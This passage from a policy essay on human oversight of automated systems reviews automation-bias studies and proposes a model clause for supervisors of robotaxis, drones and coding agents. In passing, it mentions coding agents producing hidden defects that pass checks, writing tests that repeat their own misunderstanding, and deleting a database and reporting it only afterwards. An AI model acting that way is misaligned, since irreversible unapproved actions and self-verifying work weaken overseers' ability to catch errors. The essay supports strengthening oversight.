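Defenders of oversight can answer that many experiments tested people who had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of the studies showing automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker in three studies of experts doing realistic work, and the four studies that found no bias all used such experts. In many of the studies that found bias, participants also had to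 make predictions that nobody could check at the time, such as whether someone would reoffend, whereas a remote assistant can at least look at whether a bus has its stop arm out.

There is also evidence that experts catch errors. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the AI system's responses. The cardiologists usually noticed these details, and assessments made with the system contained fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it may leave out inventions nobody noticed.

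Human review can reduce a system's errors and still leave many uncorrected. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes software used in Michigan that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when someone reviewed them. Review probably helped, although the reviewed cases may have been different from the others.

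### Whether people catch errors

Software agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little help, now raise the same problem in offices. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code that visibly failed for another two, and code with a hidden defect for the other two. The code with hidden defects passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

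Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round. After seeing their results, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have exposed the fault. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

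Doctors also do worse when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those who received correct suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of bad advice rather than "AI exposure", the newsletter's explanation. If the gap came entirely from the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

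*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 2,784 people who labelled data with AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI.

Several conditions went with better detection in the coding study.

- Skill. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference.
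- Time. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to repair the code.
- A recent warning. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

The defenders' point about expertise has limits, because a machine's wrong suggestions can mislead even experts doing a familiar task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%.

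None of these experiments measured remote supervisors at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. A drafter can use these experiments to decide what a company must test, but not to set one error rate for every control room.

### Six choices in order

**The person's function** comes first because the other choices depend on it. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a human in a system. The person may correct errors, act as a backstop in a failure, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. They may also slow the system down, help users deal with it, preserve a job, or merely show that somebody has done something. These functions require different powers. For example, a person must be able to change a result to correct errors,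 but may only need to understand a decision to explain it.

Crootof and colleagues also warn against what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who divide the work this way can end up with the faults of both, such as a slow person approving the output of an inflexible program, when they expected the best of both. The rule therefore has to cover the screens, training and workload as well as the person.

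**What the person can see and do** should follow from that function. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators were able to intervene, but their intervention made the accident worse. US railway rules, which are a better model, require designers of certain train control systems to give the operator adequate warning before action is necessary and timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. Where a supervisor approves decisions, Beck's result suggests also requiring that refusing take no more effort than approving.

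A response-time rule needs both a maximum time that a request may wait and a minimum time for a person to decide it properly. A rule with only the maximum rewards staff for rushing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends minimum "review budgets" for safety-critical decisions. The company should base the minimum on tests of its own staff, because the time needed to recognise a plastic bag is a poor guide to the time needed to review a payment system.

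Even one vehicle in serious trouble can leave a service short of staff. If a person supervising ten vehicles has to drive one of them, the other nine lose their supervisor. The company therefore needs a plan for reassigning those nine, as well as a plan for simultaneous failures like those in the San Francisco blackout. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, repeats a question from earlier research about how many extra operators a service needs when one vehicle requires a takeover.

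What the machine does if nobody answers is partly an engineering question, but the rule should not let a company treat a handover to a person as a safe outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. They misread the situation, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification standards, the autopilot had worked correctly because it had given the pilots the specified time to take over.

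**Liability** comes last because it should depend on what the person could do. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

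Elish writes mainly about public blame, not legal liability, and does not claim that it always falls on the operator. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer. Inquiries had traced the fault before the press reported it, which is a good reason to require detailed records.

Protecting every supervisor from liability would go too far. Crootof and colleagues suggest a workable test, under which a person can fairly be held responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

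### A model clause

The clause below puts these choices into a form that a regulator could adapt. "Supervisor" means anyone who approves, answers, watches or intervenes.

1. The company must list the decisions that wait for a supervisor and the events to which a supervisor must respond, and state what the supervisor contributes to each. It may leave a decision to the machine if it shows the regulator that waiting for a person would not make the outcome safer or fairer.
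2. The supervisor must have enough evidence to find an error without relying on the machine's own conclusion, and must be able to refuse, change or stop the action. Refusing must be as easy as approving.
3. The company must test its ordinary staff with planted errors, report how many they miss, and set the least time that a supervisor needs for each kind of decision. It must also set the longest time that a request may wait. It may not assign work that breaks either limit.
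4. The company must show that it can keep within both limits in an emergency that the regulator chooses, or safely withdraw machines until it can.
5. If no answer arrives in time, the machine must enter a state that the company has shown to be safe for that place and task. Silence does not count as approval.
6. The company must compensate anyone injured through a fault of the machine or a supervisor, including a contractor's staff. A supervisor is personally liable only for carelessness, and only if they had the evidence, power and time that this clause requires. The company must keep records that show whether they did.

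A regulator would still have to decide how many missed errors are acceptable. That number should be much lower for errors in driving a school bus than for spelling mistakes on a website.

### Three tests of the clause

Each arrangement in the table keeps a person in the loop, and each fails the fuller clause.

| Arrangement | "A human in the loop" | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi waits for an assistant's answer, but the company has never measured how often such answers are wrong | Passes | Fails paragraph 3 |
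| A coordinator approves the routes of twenty drones, but can land them only one at a time in a storm | Passes | Fails paragraph 4 |
| An employee approves 90 software changes an hour | Passes | Fails paragraph 3 |

In the Austin school bus incident, the robotaxi waited and a remote assistant made the decision, which satisfied the short rule. Under the model clause, the company would have to show that its assistants could see the bus's lights and stop arms clearly, and how often they answered this kind of question wrongly. The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see, so it is impossible to tell whether the arrangement would have failed paragraph 2.

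The clause would give the company a reason to treat the two errors differently, though it could not guarantee a correct answer. An assistant who wrongly says that a bus is loading children delays the car by a few minutes, but if the assistant misses a bus that is loading, the car may drive past children crossing the road. The company could therefore require a second assistant to confirm a "no".

The short rule is weakest in a blackout. When robotaxis stop at junctions with no working traffic lights because too few people are available to answer them, every waiting car still counts as having a human in the loop. Paragraph 4 would require the company to have enough staff or take cars off the road.

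A coordinator who watches drones and can order them to land is on the loop, so the operation would fail a strict reading of the short rule even if it was safe. The company could comply by having the coordinator approve each drone's route before take-off. This would add a human decision, but it wouldn't help a drone that gets into trouble ten minutes later.

The model clause starts with the events that need a response, such as a failing battery or a storm. Suppose the coordinator needs 30 seconds to choose a landing place for each drone. If all twenty must land, the last one waits nine and a half minutes before the coordinator looks at it. The company could satisfy the clause by adding a single command that sends every drone to a landing place chosen in advance, or by having the drones land there automatically.

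It would also have to run its tests with drones. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people who monitored aerial vehicles were less aware of the situation and had a higher workload than people who monitored ground vehicles. One person may therefore be able to safely supervise fewer drones than pavement robots. When participants could feel alerts as well as see them, their awareness improved and their workload did not increase, so better equipment might let one person supervise more machines.

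Suppose one employee supervises 30 coding agents, and each submits a change for approval every 20 minutes. That is 90 changes an hour, which leaves 40 seconds for each. The work would need about 16 people if each change took the 10.8 minutes that successful participants spent in the coding study, and almost nine if it took the 5.8 minutes spent by those who missed the defect. These times include getting the agent to write the code, so review alone would be quicker, but 40 seconds still seems too short for a complicated change.

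The employer may not have to hire 15 more people. Under paragraph 1, it could let agents make minor, easily reversed changes and require approval only for changes that affect payments, customer data or security. If each review takes 10.8 minutes, one employee could do about four an hour, which is close to the 70% workload at which performance fell in the missile experiment.

The timing of the approval matters as much as the number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output does not reliably catch its errors, some of which are costly or irreversible. An agent should therefore ask before it deletes a database rather than report the deletion afterwards. If nobody answers, it can usually save its work and wait. But an agent halfway through moving customer records may need to finish or undo the transfer first, just as a pavement robot may need to clear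 a crossing before it stops.

Paragraph 2 deals with the limits of having an agent check its own work. Some participants in the coding study asked the agent to do this or to write its own tests. This can help, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. The employee therefore needs the original requirements and a way to try their own examples.

### What the fuller clause costs

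Staffing is the most obvious cost, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. A company would have to run its own tests to learn how much review its system needs, and a small company may find those tests harder to afford.

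Software can make better use of reviewers' attention by withholding its recommendation when it is unsure, so that the person decides alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, found that this limited the harm from bad advice but increased false negatives, in which the clinician missed a real problem. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a missed problem is.

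**Delay** affects people who never deal with the company. While a second assistant confirms that no school bus is loading, the robotaxi holds up the traffic behind it. Each additional approval makes a queue more likely, and the company may then have to withdraw cars under paragraph 4 when passengers most need a ride.

**A loss of safety** is the most serious drawback. No sensible rule would make a car wait for permission to brake for a child. In less obvious cases, a person may decide more slowly than the machine and no better. During the San Francisco blackout, cars that waited for confirmation helped block the streets. People can also replace a good decision with a bad one. Green cites evidence that US judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants, and often made harsher decisions for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

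This is why paragraph 1 lets a company remove the person from a decision. The exception is open to abuse, because companies that want to cut staff will say their machines do better alone. The regulator should ask the company to compare the machine alone with the machine and its supervisor together, under the workload the supervisor would really have. The comparison must include rare and difficult cases, since a person who adds nothing on 10,000 ordinary trips may still prevent a death on the next one.
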